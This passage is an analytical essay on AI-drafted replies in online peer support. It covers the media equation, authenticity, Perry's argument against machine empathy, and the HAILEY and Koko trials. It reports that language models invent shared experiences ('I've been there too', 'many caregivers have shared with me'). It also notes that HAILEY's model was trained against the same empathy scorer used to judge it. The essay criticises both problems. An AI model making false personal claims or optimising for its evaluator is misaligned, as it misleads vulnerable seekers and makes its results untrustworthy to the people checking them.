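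The prediction also depends on the seeker seeing the machine as the source of the reply. Gambino and colleagues stress that the theory applies only when people see a computer as a source in its own right, and that computers often serve as a channel between two people. A reply that Ana sends from an AI draft falls between these two cases. If the man still feels understood, he may be responding to Ana, who read his post and chose to answer it. That would be good for the platform, but it would provide little evidence about the media equation, which needs testing on replies with no person involved.

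### Do the premises hold?

The near-repetition of the 2019 chatbot study partly supports the first premise, because human-sounding wording still made a chatbot seem more present, though not clearly warmer. But softening words may work differently when a machine produces them. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) analysed 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people, measuring how closely each message matched the one before it in vocabulary, style and emotional tone. Hedges, apologies and thanks tended to go with closer matching in the next turn between people, but with looser matching when ChatGPT used them. This is only a correlation, and the conversations also differed in purpose, since the ChatGPT users were putting requests to an assistant while the human pairs were chatting as equals. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a phrase which brings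 people closer will do the same when it comes from a model.

The replications mainly concern the second premise. If a social cue automatically triggered a social response in everyone, Heyselaar's participants should have been more polite to the computer that had just taught them. Her result is compatible with a small effect, or with an automatic response that people have learned specifically for machines. In either case, one can't assume that a social cue will produce the response.

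The third premise matters most for disclosure, and a study of brain activity tests it fairly directly. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 59 Mandarin speakers as they read short dialogues. In one, somebody says they have eaten fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" Both groups read the same words, but one believed a person had written the replies and the other believed an AI companion had.

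Readers' brains respond differently to ironic and literal remarks, and this difference was smaller when readers thought the remarks came from an AI.

| Time after the key word appeared | Reply believed to be from a person | Reply believed to be from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 150–300 milliseconds | 0.50 microvolts | 0.21 microvolts |
| 450–900 milliseconds | 0.62 microvolts | 0.35 microvolts |

The earlier window is much too soon for anyone to have reasoned about what a machine can mean. Reeves and Nass thought that such a correction took effort, but here knowing the source had an effect immediately and apparently without effort. About half of the response still remained, which fits the weak form of the theory and counts against the strong form.

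This finding may not fully carry over to comforting messages, because the readers were watching other people's conversations rather than being addressed themselves. Irony also depends especially on the speaker's intention. When asked afterwards, readers were much more likely to attribute an odd reply to misunderstanding if it came from an AI, and a sincere "that must really hurt" leaves less room for that explanation.

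There is little direct evidence for the fourth premise. Kleinert and colleagues measured closeness, which is related to feeling understood, and found that it grew even when participants believed their partner was an AI. However, *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots* found that people rated a chatbot that gave feedback as less benevolent than a human teacher. Benevolence is close to the motivational component of empathy, the wish to help. A reader might therefore respond automatically to friendly words without feeling that anyone cares. The theory gives no reason to expect all three components of empathy to hold up equally well once readers are told that an AI drafted the reply.

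### Why a lower rating does not settle it

Suppose the man gives the reply a lower empathy rating once he learns that a model wrote it. That would refute the strong form as a claim about ratings, but the media equation could still hold as a claim about automatic behaviour. A question such as "How empathic was this reply?" invites him to stop and think. He may reason that a program can't care about him and mark the reply down, even if it comforted him when he read it.

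Most of the evidence for the theory also consists of ratings, but the politeness experiments used them to measure tact without telling participants. Empathy ratings openly measure the quality that people doubt machines have.

A high rating after disclosure would not confirm the theory either. The man might call the reply understanding because it describes his situation correctly, just as someone might call a good questionnaire perceptive. He would then be judging the text, not necessarily treating the machine as a social being.

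Behaviour is a better test, provided that it costs the seeker something and brings no practical reward. Three kinds would be informative.

Forum members often thank people who reply, and a researcher can count how often they do the same for replies they know came from a machine. Thanking a chatbot in the middle of a conversation is weaker evidence for the theory, because courtesy can be useful. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* reports research in which polite prompts could produce better answers from a language model. This problem doesn't arise when a seeker gives thanks for a final forum reply and wants nothing more from the machine.

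**Reciprocity.** A test modelled on Fogg and Nass's could ask seekers, a day after they receive a reply, to label some messages to help improve the system that wrote the reply. Because of the Japanese results, the test should also record whether seekers help the platform or other members instead.

People who feel understood tend to disclose more, so a seeker's next message can help show whether a reply made them feel understood. The evidence so far is mixed. Kleinert and colleagues found no difference in the share of self-disclosing words, but *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants revealed more to a chatbot when they believed it was a person. People can also disclose more to a machine for reasons that aren't social, since they may confess something to a program because it will not think less of them.

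Comparing a warm machine reply with an equally accurate but plain one tests the weak form on all of these measures. If seekers know that a machine wrote both replies but still thank, help or confide in the warm one more, the warm wording has had an effect that disclosure did not remove. Testing the strong form also requires a group who believe that a person wrote the replies. If a well-powered experiment found no difference between the warm and plain replies on any measure, that would be evidence against the theory, and its defenders could not attribute the result to deliberate judgement.

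Time also matters. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. Support seekers, by contrast, may come back for months. Mitiaeva and Xiao cite research in which people's politeness declined faster over a conversation with AI than over one with another person. A seeker might give warm thanks for the first machine reply but stop doing so by the tenth.

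### What the theory predicts for the supporter

Ana deals with the machine directly, so it is more clearly a source for her. In the relevant precedent, the desert survival experiment, sharing an evaluation with the computer made students conform to it, but sharing a team colour did not. Some later accounts credit the wrong factor. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, for example, reports that people cooperate more with a computer that shares their team colour.

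Ana, working with her drafting tool, is in much the same position as those students. She and the tool produce one reply, which the seeker is grateful for, ignores or resents as a whole. If the media equation applies, she should come to regard the tool as a teammate, overrate its suggestions and defer to its wording. Judging by the desert experiment, telling Ana that she and the tool will receive a joint score should have more effect than calling the tool a "partner" or giving it the platform's colours, which should do little.

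The parallel is closer for AI revisions than for AI drafts. The students ranked the items themselves before they saw the computer's ranking, so the researchers could measure how much they changed their rankings afterward. Ana, too, has written something of her own before she asks for a revision. When she starts from an AI draft, she may not have formed a view that she could abandon. To measure how much she defers to the draft, a researcher first has to find out what she would have written without it.

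There is also evidence that compliance with machines is not especially social. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that people may like an AI with more personality but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. If people complied because they felt they had a companion, the friendlier system should have more influence. They may instead follow a machine because they think it is competent. People can also adapt to a machine because they think it is limited. *Who Accommodates Whom?* describes earlier research in which people copied a computer's sentence structures more than a person's, which the researchers attributed to a belief that the computer would not understand much else.

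### Teamwork or saved effort?

A simpler explanation for accepting drafts is that it saves work. Ana might need ten minutes to write a thoughtful reply to the man's post, but only a second to press "send" on a draft. If that is why she accepts drafts, she would accept a decent one just as readily from a list of stock phrases, and any feelings she has about the tool would make no difference.

The two explanations suggest different design changes. If Ana accepts drafts to save effort, a platform could reduce her deference by making her write something first. If she accepts them out of loyalty to a teammate, writing first might not be enough, and the platform would do better to make the tool seem less like a colleague and to score her contribution separately.

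Observing volunteers at work will not show whether they accept drafts to save effort or as a social response to the tool, because both explanations predict that Ana will accept more drafts when the tool has been helpful and the deadline is near. Tiring her out would not help either, because a tired person has more reason to save effort, and Reeves and Nass also expected tired people to be worse at resisting a social response.

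An experiment could separate them by varying two things. The first is whether accepting the draft saves work. Half the supporters would see the draft before writing anything. The other half would write a complete reply, then see the draft and choose which to send with one click, so accepting the draft would save them no work.

The second is how the tool appears. For half of each group, it would be a partner that had exchanged comments with the supporter on practice posts and would receive the same score as the supporter for each reply. For the rest, the same drafts would come from a phrase library. Everyone would get credit only for the reply they sent, so all would have the same incentive to choose the better one, unlike in the desert experiment. Everyone would also read the same statement about how well earlier drafts had done, to keep beliefs about the tool's competence equal.

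Some drafts should contain a flaw that a careful supporter would notice, such as "I've been where you are" from someone who has not. A supporter who sends one of these instead of their own sound reply is showing deference, whereas accepting a good draft may just be good judgement. The table gives invented figures for the share of flawed drafts that supporters would send under each explanation.

| Explanation | Draft first, partner | Draft first, phrase library | Own reply first, partner | Own reply first, phrase library |
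|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved effort only | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Conformity to a teammate only | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Both | 60% | 45% | 30% | 10% |

Supporters who had written their own reply would probably be attached to it, so they might accept fewer drafts in the last two columns even if effort played no part. The deciding comparison is therefore between those two columns. The draft saves no work in either, so if supporters still send flawed drafts from the partner more often than from the phrase library, saved effort cannot be the reason. A further group, who believed that the same drafts came from another volunteer, would show how similarly supporters respond to machine and human partners.

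## What would make an AI-assisted reply genuine

Suppose Ana deletes "I've been where you are" from the AI draft and sends the man the rest. She means every sentence that remains, but she wrote none of them. One reader might call her reply genuine and another might call it fake, and both could be right, because people use "genuine" for at least four properties of a supportive message:

- A reply is *sincere* if the sender feels the concern it expresses.
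- It is *chosen* if the sender decided what to say.
- It is *self-written* if the sender composed the words.
- It is *true* if its factual claims, such as "I have been through this too", are correct.

None of these makes a reply good. Ana's first attempt, "Don't worry, something better will come along", was sincere, chosen and self-written, but it missed the point of the man's post.

Scholars of the arts draw some of the same distinctions. Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, find three themes in the literature on authenticity in creative work. "Source" is whether one can trace a work to a particular origin, which is close to being self-written. "Value" is whether a creator's inner state matches what they express, which is close to sincerity. "Category" is whether a work fits people's beliefs about its kind, and members of a peer-support forum presumably believe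 that replies come from peers. None of the three covers whether factual claims are true, perhaps because novelists, unlike peer supporters, are free to invent a bereavement.

### What each kind of help puts at risk

| Property | AI draft | AI revision | AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | The draft expresses concern whether or not Ana feels any | A suggestion may express more than Ana feels | Ana may learn caring phrases without caring more |
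| Chosen | The model selects the content and Ana approves it | Ana selects the content, but a suggestion can replace it | Ana selects the content |
| Self-written | No, unless she rewrites it | Partly | Yes |
| True | The model may invent facts about Ana | An inserted sentence may do the same | Ana makes every claim herself |

Supporters seem to care more about choosing a reply than about writing it. Kim and colleagues found that PeerPen users' sense of ownership depended on who had started and directed the writing, not on how much of the text came from the AI. This finding is about how writers feel, and they can misjudge their own influence, but it suggests a better design for a drafting tool. If the tool first prompted Ana for what she wanted to say, and she typed "sorry for him, ask who he can talk to", it could write a reply from her notes, and she would have chosen its content.

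PeerPen's draft button accepts no such notes. If Ana simply approves its draft, one way to judge how much she chose is to ask what she would have done with a different one. If she would have sent any competent reply, then she didn't decide not to mention the money or to end on a question.

Coaching is the safest of the three. In *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, Landes and Everett call a chatbot's empathy fake but argue that any empathy a person develops with its help is real. They compare it to five dollars, which is still five dollars whether it was earned, found or stolen. The comparison works for sincerity, since Ana's concern for the man is hers whether she learned it from a grandmother or a program. But it assumes that the coaching has changed what she feels. Landes and Everett worry that training could instead encourage a "performative focus on merely saying the right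 things", and a coach that comments only on wording, as the one in Lend an Ear did, can't detect whether that has happened.

### Hard cases

People have long sent each other words they did not write. West (2018), in *Understanding Authenticity in Commercial Sentiment*, opens with a complaint that greeting cards are "little one-dollar folded paper emotional prostitutes". Ohio State News' *Valentine Cards May Be Cliched and Stereotypical, But They Show True Feelings* quotes Shank, a historian of cards, on the comedy of "buying someone else's words to say something deeply personal". Yet a card can be sincere, and the buyer often takes some trouble to choose it. The recipient can also see that the verse is printed, so nobody is misled. A seeker who gets an unmarked AI draft will assume that the supporter wrote it, so the greeting card is a good precedent only for drafts that the platform discloses.

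Translation is an easier case. If Ana wrote her reply in Portuguese and a program put it into English, the program would have chosen every English word, but few people would think the message any less hers. Pursuit's *Don't let AI give your eulogy* calls AI "a lifeline" for people who are dyslexic, stressed or writing in a second language, although its author thinks people lose a lot by handing over eulogies and wedding vows. This defence of AI covers help with putting Ana's meaning into words, but not the revision that replaces her reassurance with "That must be crushing", because that sentence means something different.

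Suppose Ana reads the post, feels for the man and cannot get past "I'm sorry". She generates a draft, recognises what she had wanted to say, and sends it. Kumar and colleagues found that people often feel more empathy than they express, so the draft may represent her feelings better than her own words would have. The Bullshit Machines, an online course about language models, advises against using a model for a condolence letter and says that passing off a machine's words as one's own undermines the sincerity of an apology. The objection to passing off is sound, but it concerns authorship. Ana has misled the man about who wrote the reply, but not about how she feels.

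A sender who lacks words can even move the recipient by asking an AI for help. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interviewee called Kelly describes nearly crying when she discovered that her mother had consulted an AI about how to communicate with her. She was touched by how hard her mother was working to get closer. But seeking advice is more like getting coaching than sending an AI-written draft, and few strangers on a forum share the kind of history that Kelly and her mother have.

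A sender may also not know what they feel. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) describes people who turn to AI to work out what they feel, not just to find words for it. If Ana did this, the draft would have no settled feeling to match. She might come to feel what it describes, or only think it sounds right, and she could have trouble telling which had happened.

In the next case, Ana presses the button and sends the draft without reading it or the post. By luck, the draft fits the man's situation perfectly. It could be identical to the reply she sent when she was lost for words, so raters would give both the same score for expressed empathy. But she did not choose this one, and it is hard to call it sincere. She may care about people in distress generally, but she cannot be concerned that this man was passed over for promotion if she does not know it happened.

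The Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, calls using AI to express sympathy "emotional outsourcing" and argues that the problem is not the lack of a human author, since students would also be disappointed if their university paid a freelancer to express its sympathy. Writing the words oneself is not enough either, because someone could reuse an old love letter for a new partner. To be sincere, a message therefore has to be meant for the person who receives it, which requires the supporter to read the post.

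### "I've been there too"

Inventing a shared experience is a different fault, because the claim is false however much the sender cares. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows how such claims get into AI replies. The researchers coded 1,000 human replies from two forums for people who look after relatives with dementia, according to the kind of personal story in each. Members described how they had moved a father into residential care, how a mother had found another way to use the stove after the family turned it off, and how they had felt guilty and later stopped feeling that way. The researchers then prompted three language models to answer posts from the same forums as a peer would, and coded between 196 and 224 replies from each model.

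The models were good at naming and accepting emotions but rarely told a story. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the human replies and 0.9% of the models'. The models also differed in how they filled the gap:

- LLaMA sometimes claimed the experience outright, with "I've been there too".
- GPT-4o-mini usually generalised, with "many caregivers share these feelings".
- MedGemma mostly reflected the feeling back, with "it makes complete sense that you would feel afraid".

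Some replies used the subtler phrase "many caregivers have shared with me", which implies that the model has listened to carers. Goel and colleagues do not report how often the false claims occurred. All three models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may behave differently.

Their distinction between what needs real experience and what doesn't is useful regardless of the model. Telling someone their guilt is understandable doesn't require personal experience. But "I felt guilty too, and I got through it" is persuasive because the speaker went through it, and practical advice about what worked is persuasive for the same reason.

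The problem is worse with an AI draft than with a chatbot. Someone who knows they are talking to a program can discount "I've been there too". When Ana sends the same sentence, it becomes a believable claim about her. The man might ask how she coped, and she would have to confess or invent more. If she really has been passed over for promotion, the sentence is true and she can send it in good conscience, even though the draft was only a guess.

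### Perry's argument against machine empathy

Ana can delete a false claim, rewrite a sentence and choose a different question, but the model cannot supply any concern. The psychologist Anat Perry built an argument on this in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote its main claims, which one can set out in five steps:

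1. People want more from empathy than the right words. They want someone to share their feelings, and they want a sign that they matter.
2. A machine has no feelings, so it cannot share anyone's pain or joy.
3. Human empathy takes time and emotional effort, and people have only so much of it. Receiving it is therefore a sign that one matters to the giver.
4. A machine's reply has "no emotional or time cost", so it is no such sign.
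5. Once people know that a machine produced the words, they can get neither of the things they wanted.

Some evidence supports the first step. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) mostly said that human empathy differs from AI empathy because it involves resonating with another person and caring about them. A commenter quoted in *A bridge, not a destination* wrote that healing began with a therapist's "abject horror" at the commenter's past. Calm, accurate phrasing would not have had the same effect.

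But people may not always want this. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the abilities an empathic system needs depend on its use, and *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes defining empathy by what it does in a relationship instead of by what the empathiser feels, a definition a machine could meet. Changing the definition does not give the commenter what the therapist gave, though, so Perry's point about shared feeling still holds, even if shared feeling is no longer what we call empathy.

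The second step is about current machines, and Perry has since narrowed it. She told Nautilus that chatbots can express an understanding of someone's perspective and a wish to relieve their pain, but that a chatbot claiming to share the experience is "just faking it".

Tagesson and Stenseke dispute the third and fifth steps. They cite an experiment in which people became more empathic after learning that empathy is unlimited, and doubt that anyone would value a hug less because the hugger believed this. They are probably right. But a hug takes time and attention whatever the hugger believes about empathy, so the example does not show that what the hugger gives up is irrelevant.

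They object to the fifth step, arguing that a recipient's attitude cannot settle whether empathy is genuine, since a parent's empathy has value even if the child doubts it. They add that attitudes can change, citing a study in which people found an AI more empathetic after being led to believe that it had caring motives. These two replies are in tension, because if a child's doubt cannot make a parent's empathy fake, a user's belief cannot make a program's empathy real. The study shows that perceived empathy can increase, but it does not challenge the second step.

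### When a caring person adopts the words

Perry's argument is about a machine that answers alone, and much of it fails once Ana is involved. She can feel for the man, so the second step is false of her. She also made an effort for him: she opened his post at one in the morning, read it and decided that the draft would do. The fourth step still holds in a weaker form, because the draft saved her the work of writing and the man lost whatever he could have learned from that work.

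*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) explains this loss. Putting a feeling into words takes effort, and that effort is part of the evidence for the feeling. When the sender has AI help, the recipient cannot tell whether the sender feels something deeply or merely knows they ought to express it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 members read the man's post, and 100 of them care about him. Without help, 60 of those who care and 20 of the others write a warm reply, so 75% of the warm replies are sincere. With a draft button, 95 of those who care and 90 of the others might write one, and only about 51% would be sincere. The man could receive more sincere replies, 95 instead of 60, but have less reason to believe any one of them.

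The figure of 90 is probably too high for a forum, where nobody has to answer and an indifferent reader can scroll past. Choosing to reply is therefore still some evidence that a person cares, as long as it takes more than a click. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish effort that shows attention from effort that only keeps people from taking part, such as struggling with how to begin. If a tool removed that struggle but still required Ana to read the post and say what she wanted to tell the man, her reply would keep most of the evidence that she cares.

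Is it enough that Ana cares, if an AI drafted the words? *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* (Battisti, 2025) treats AI that comes between two people as a separate moral problem from relationships with AI. The Common Reader's *Writing is Like Making Love* explains the idea through romance, where trust and intimacy can depend on the right person saying the words. Ana and the man have no such intimacy, so he does not need the words to come from her in particular, but he is relying on someone having read what he wrote.

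### The defence of empathic AI

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) considers whether a machine's expressions of empathy help the people who receive them, and sets aside whether the machine can be empathic. It argues that if more people feel heard, that is a gain whatever is going on inside the program.

They give several grounds for optimism. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's bedside manner to that of doctors answering questions on Reddit, and people who confide in chatbots feel as good afterwards as those who confide in another person. Simulated empathy can also affect someone who knows it is simulated, much as a television character can move a viewer. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* said that, for comfort, "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that the AI has empathy.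 Finally, ChatGPT did not seem to tire or favour one group over another, although this rests on the researchers' own informal tests.

This responds to the conclusion people might draw from Perry, that machine empathy is worthless, but not to her premises. Inzlicht and colleagues cite her view that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, and call it an open empirical question. They also acknowledge that the health professionals were third parties, who may judge a message differently from the person it is meant to comfort.

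Their case is strongest when the alternative is silence, as it may be for a forum member who has waited a day for an answer. But they say users must know the source, because empathic AI without transparency is "dishonest and manipulative". An undisclosed AI draft breaks that condition unless the human sender makes a difference. Ana's concern makes some difference because the feeling the man infers is real, but it makes no difference if she sent the draft unread.

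### Crowds and placebos

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton (2026) accepts that people often prefer AI replies but disputes what follows from this. Thornton makes two comparisons, one about why the replies are good and one about whether people should use them.

The first comparison is with the wisdom of the crowd. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at the weight of an animal at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was close to the truth. Language models learn from the writing of huge numbers of people, and Thornton thinks something similar removes the clumsiness of individual replies. "We are not getting AI empathy," he said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy." On this view, a model can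 write a better reply than Ana without superhuman insight into the man.

The trouble is that averaging removes only some kinds of error. If *n* people make guesses that share an error *b*, and each also has an independent random error with variance *σ*², the expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

Averaging over a larger crowd reduces individual errors but not the errors its members share. Peer supporters do share an error, since their replies on TalkLife show little empathy on average. A model that averaged those replies would show about as little. Something else has to explain the high ratings of AI replies, and an obvious candidate is that developers also train chatbots on people's judgements of which answers are better. Averaging is a better explanation for the similarity among AI replies that *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports.

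Even if many people meant the sentences that the model learned from, that would not make its replies genuine, because none of them meant those sentences for this man.

In his second comparison, Thornton likens empathic AI to a placebo to argue that even clear benefits may not justify adopting it. Mindful AI's newsletter *People Now Rate AI Empathy Higher Than Human Empathy* summarises the reasoning. A placebo can bring real relief, but doctors may not lie to patients to produce it, because the deception does harm that the relief does not make up for. Empathic words from a machine may likewise comfort people by suggesting a concern that does not exist.

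Unlike a placebo, however, a reply has an active ingredient, which is its content. "You are not stupid for trying" may help the man see his failure differently, as the same sentence in a book might. Only *H* − *M*, the part of a warm reply's rating that disappears once readers know a machine wrote it, depends on a belief about the source. A platform that discloses its AI gives up that part but can offer the rest honestly. The placebo comparison is therefore a good argument against hiding the AI, but a much weaker one against using it.

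Thornton has other reasons for caution, including that constant affirmation could draw people away from more demanding human company. He would prefer AI to help people support each other. Ana's drafting tool does that, but the placebo problem can return if she doesn't tell the man she used it. He believes that she wrote the reply and that she cares about him. If she read his post and meant what she sent, he is wrong only about who wrote it.

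## Peer-support systems that drafted or revised replies

Real peer supporters have used tools much like Ana's. In 2021, 139 TalkLife members wrote replies with HAILEY, which suggests AI revisions, and in 2022 Koko added AI drafts to its live service for a few days. HAILEY used a version of GPT-2 and Koko used GPT-3, both early OpenAI language models. Because these models are far weaker than those of 2026, we can't judge from either system how good an AI-assisted reply could be today, but both provide better evidence of what volunteers do with such help.

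### The HAILEY trial

Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 people through an advertisement on TalkLife and randomly assigned 139 to write with HAILEY and 161 to write without it. For safety, they ran the trial outside the platform, on an interface that resembled it. Each participant answered ten old TalkLife posts. Both groups' posts came from the same pool, from which the researchers had removed posts about suicide or self-harm. Before writing, both groups received a short training in empathy, with definitions and examples. TalkLife supporters don't normally get this training. Sessions took about 20 minutes, and replies averaged 26 words.

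Participants with HAILEY saw the question "Would you like some help with your response?" above the text box. Suppose the post reads "My job is becoming more and more stressful with each passing day", and the supporter has typed "Don't worry! I'm there for you." If the supporter clicks the prompt, HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept either suggestion with a click, edit it, ask for others or ignore them. Supporters could also click the prompt while the box was empty, in which case HAILEY worked more like a drafting tool.

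Other TalkLife users read pairs of replies to the same post, one from each group, and chose the more empathic one. Software also scored every reply for empathy from 0 to 6, using the scheme from the 2020 TalkLife study.

| Supporters | Average score with HAILEY | Average score without | Judges preferred the HAILEY reply | Judges preferred the unassisted reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.77 | 1.48 | 46.9% | 37.4% |
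| Found writing hard | 1.74 | 1.25 | 49.1% | 34.0% |
| Did not find writing hard | 1.79 | 1.60 | 44.6% | 41.5% |

HAILEY slightly improved the replies on both measures. The judges rated 15.7% of pairs equal and preferred the HAILEY reply in about 56% of the rest, where 50% would mean no difference. The average score rose by 19.6%, but this was a small gain because the starting score was so low. Even with HAILEY's help, the typical reply scored less than 2 out of 6.

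The published significance tests also make the result look more certain than it is. They treat the 3,000 replies as independent, although each participant wrote ten, and someone who writes one warm reply will probably write others. For example, if the scores of one person's replies correlate at 0.3, the usual correction divides the test statistics by √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9. The statistic for the automatic score then falls from 5.46 to 2.8, and the one for the judges from 4.15 to 2.2. Both still exceed the conventional threshold of about 2, the second only narrowly.

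The unassisted group's replies averaged 1.48, about a third higher than the 1.11 that real TalkLife replies to the same posts had scored. That difference of 0.37 is larger than the 0.29 that HAILEY added. The short training and the instruction to be empathic may each have contributed, but people who volunteer for such a study may also care more than most about supporting others. The trial cannot separate these causes. Still, a platform that wants warmer replies should probably try a few minutes of training before, or alongside, a writing tool.

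Supporters who found writing hard gained most from HAILEY. They scored 38.9% higher with it than without it, compared with 11.9% for those who did not find writing hard, and the two groups scored almost the same when using it. But participants reported their difficulties at the end, when using HAILEY might already have changed how hard the task felt. Those who reported difficulty with HAILEY may therefore differ from those who reported it without. Prior experience is a safer way to divide participants because the researchers asked about it beforehand. Among the 95 participants who had never given peer support online, replies written with HAILEY scored 33.7% higher than unassisted ones, compared with 12.5% among the others. The researchers made both comparisons after the fact, but the results agree, and it makes sense that a tool for writing replies would do more for people who don't know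 what to write.

### The same software trained HAILEY and scored it

*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021), by the same team, describes PARTNER, the model behind HAILEY. PARTNER takes the seeker's post and a few sentences of the reply as input, then selects where to make a change. For a two-sentence reply, it can insert a sentence in one of three places, replace either sentence, or stop. It also writes any new sentence.

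The researchers trained PARTNER by reinforcement learning, which means that the model tried out changes and a formula rewarded the good ones. The reward was

*r* = *w*<sub>e</sub>*r*<sub>e</sub> + *w*<sub>f</sub>*r*<sub>f</sub> + *w*<sub>c</sub>*r*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>m</sub>*r*<sub>m</sub>,

where each *w* is a weight. The term *r*<sub>f</sub> rewards fluent English, *r*<sub>c</sub> rewards sentences that fit with the rest of the reply, and *r*<sub>m</sub> rewards replies that are specific to the post. Without the last term, the model could earn a high reward by adding "That must have been really hard for you" to everything. The empathy term is

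*r*<sub>e</sub> = *f*(new reply) − *f*(old reply),

and *f* is the automatic scorer that Sharma and colleagues had built for their 2020 study. The trial used the same scorer to measure its results.

So PARTNER had learned to write sentences that this program scores highly, and a participant who clicked "Insert" could raise the score whether or not a human reader would notice any more empathy. HAILEY used an improved version of PARTNER. Sharma and colleagues list the improvements as better-filtered data, support for several suggestions per post and a wider search over training settings, and don't mention a new reward.

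This probably did not inflate the result much for all participants together. The two groups' scores differed by 0.24 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a random HAILEY reply would score higher than a random unassisted one about 57% of the time, which is very close to the judges' 56%. The judges had played no part in training the model, and their disagreements with one another would have pulled their figure towards 50%, so there is no sign in their judgments that the software exaggerated the overall gain.

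Two of the more detailed results give reason to doubt the software's scores. People who used more suggestions got higher scores from the software, but the judges' preference for their replies rose less steeply, as one would expect if the software favoured PARTNER's way of writing. In a side experiment, 30 people could ask for the automatic score of their reply instead of suggestions, and the software's scores and the judges' preferences differed on whether this had helped. The judges' preferences are therefore better evidence than the trial's other headline result, the 19.6% that people usually quote, which came from the software's scores.

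### How supporters used HAILEY

Sharma and colleagues sorted participants by how often they asked for suggestions over the ten posts. Of the 139 people with HAILEY, 116 fell clearly into one group.

| Asked for suggestions | Supporters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 26 | 22.4% |
| Once | 7 | 6.0% |
| Often | 65 | 56.0% |
| On every post | 18 | 15.5% |

Of the 65 people who often asked for suggestions, 42 (64.6%) mainly accepted them by clicking the "Insert" and "Replace" buttons, 12 (18.5%) put the ideas into their own words, and 11 (16.9%) used none of them. Only three of the 116 people (2.6%) asked for suggestions on every post and always used them.

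The researchers conclude from this last figure that participants did not rely too heavily on the AI. The figure is too strict to support that, because someone who asked for help with nine posts and inserted every suggestion would not count among the three. How often people accepted a bad suggestion, or one worse than their own sentence, would be a better measure, but the trial did not test this. The 42 people who mostly clicked may have read each suggestion carefully and found it better, or they may have been in a hurry.

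The 26 people who never asked HAILEY for help had the lowest average score, 1.13. HAILEY may have been able to help them, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, but missing suggestions can't explain such a low score, because the control group also wrote without HAILEY and averaged 1.48. People who ignored the tool were probably less engaged with the task, which the researchers also acknowledge. This is a good reason to distrust any comparison between people who chose to use a writing tool and people who didn't, whether in a trial or on a real platform.

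Some supporters who avoided HAILEY complained that it made false claims of shared experience, like the "I've been there" in Ana's draft. One wrote that "the feedback would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". Here, real supporters noticed these claims and kept them out of their replies.

This selectiveness may also explain why the gain was modest. When PARTNER rewrote replies by itself in earlier tests, it raised their scores by an average of 1.6 points. People who could use it gained 0.29 points. The earlier tests used different replies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that supporters passed up much of the possible gain. Since the score came from the software that trained PARTNER, some of that gain may not have reflected better replies.

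After the trial, 63.3% of the HAILEY group said the suggestions were helpful, and 77.7% wanted such a tool on TalkLife or a similar platform. In the same group, 69.8% felt more confident about giving support, but this is hard to credit to HAILEY alone because participants had also just had training and practised on ten posts. They flagged 2.9% of suggestions as inappropriate or unsafe. Most of these were merely irrelevant, though one was to write "It's a bad face".

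The trial tested less than people sometimes claim. The people who had written the posts never saw the replies, so nobody knows whether HAILEY would have made them feel more understood. The judges' answers measure a text effect, the difference made by the words. The trial did not vary what readers were told about AI, so it did not test the effect of disclosure. It also ended with the tenth reply, and participants never wrote without HAILEY after using it, so it could not test whether they learned from it or came to depend on it.

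### Koko and GPT-3

Koko's replies reached people who had asked for help, unlike those in the HAILEY trial. On Koko, a user describes a problem to the chatbot Kokobot, which passes the message to other users. While waiting for a reply, the user can help somebody else. Kokobot had long offered helpers short openings, such as "I've been there". In October 2022, it began offering some helpers complete replies from GPT-3, which they could edit, send or reject.

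Koko's co-founder Rob Morris reported in a January 2023 Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, that the service had used GPT-3 to help write about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the assisted messages significantly higher than those that people wrote on their own, and response times fell by half, "to well under a minute". Koko nevertheless withdrew the feature because, Morris wrote, "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". He added that simulated empathy felt "weird, empty".

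Most readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from its users and that they lost faith in the messages when they found out. Morris then said this was wrong. In a statement he signed, Koko (2023) said that everyone who received an assisted message saw that Koko Bot had helped. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the notice read "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", and the "people" who learned about the machine were Morris and his team. They had ended the test after a few days because the messages felt "kind of sterile".

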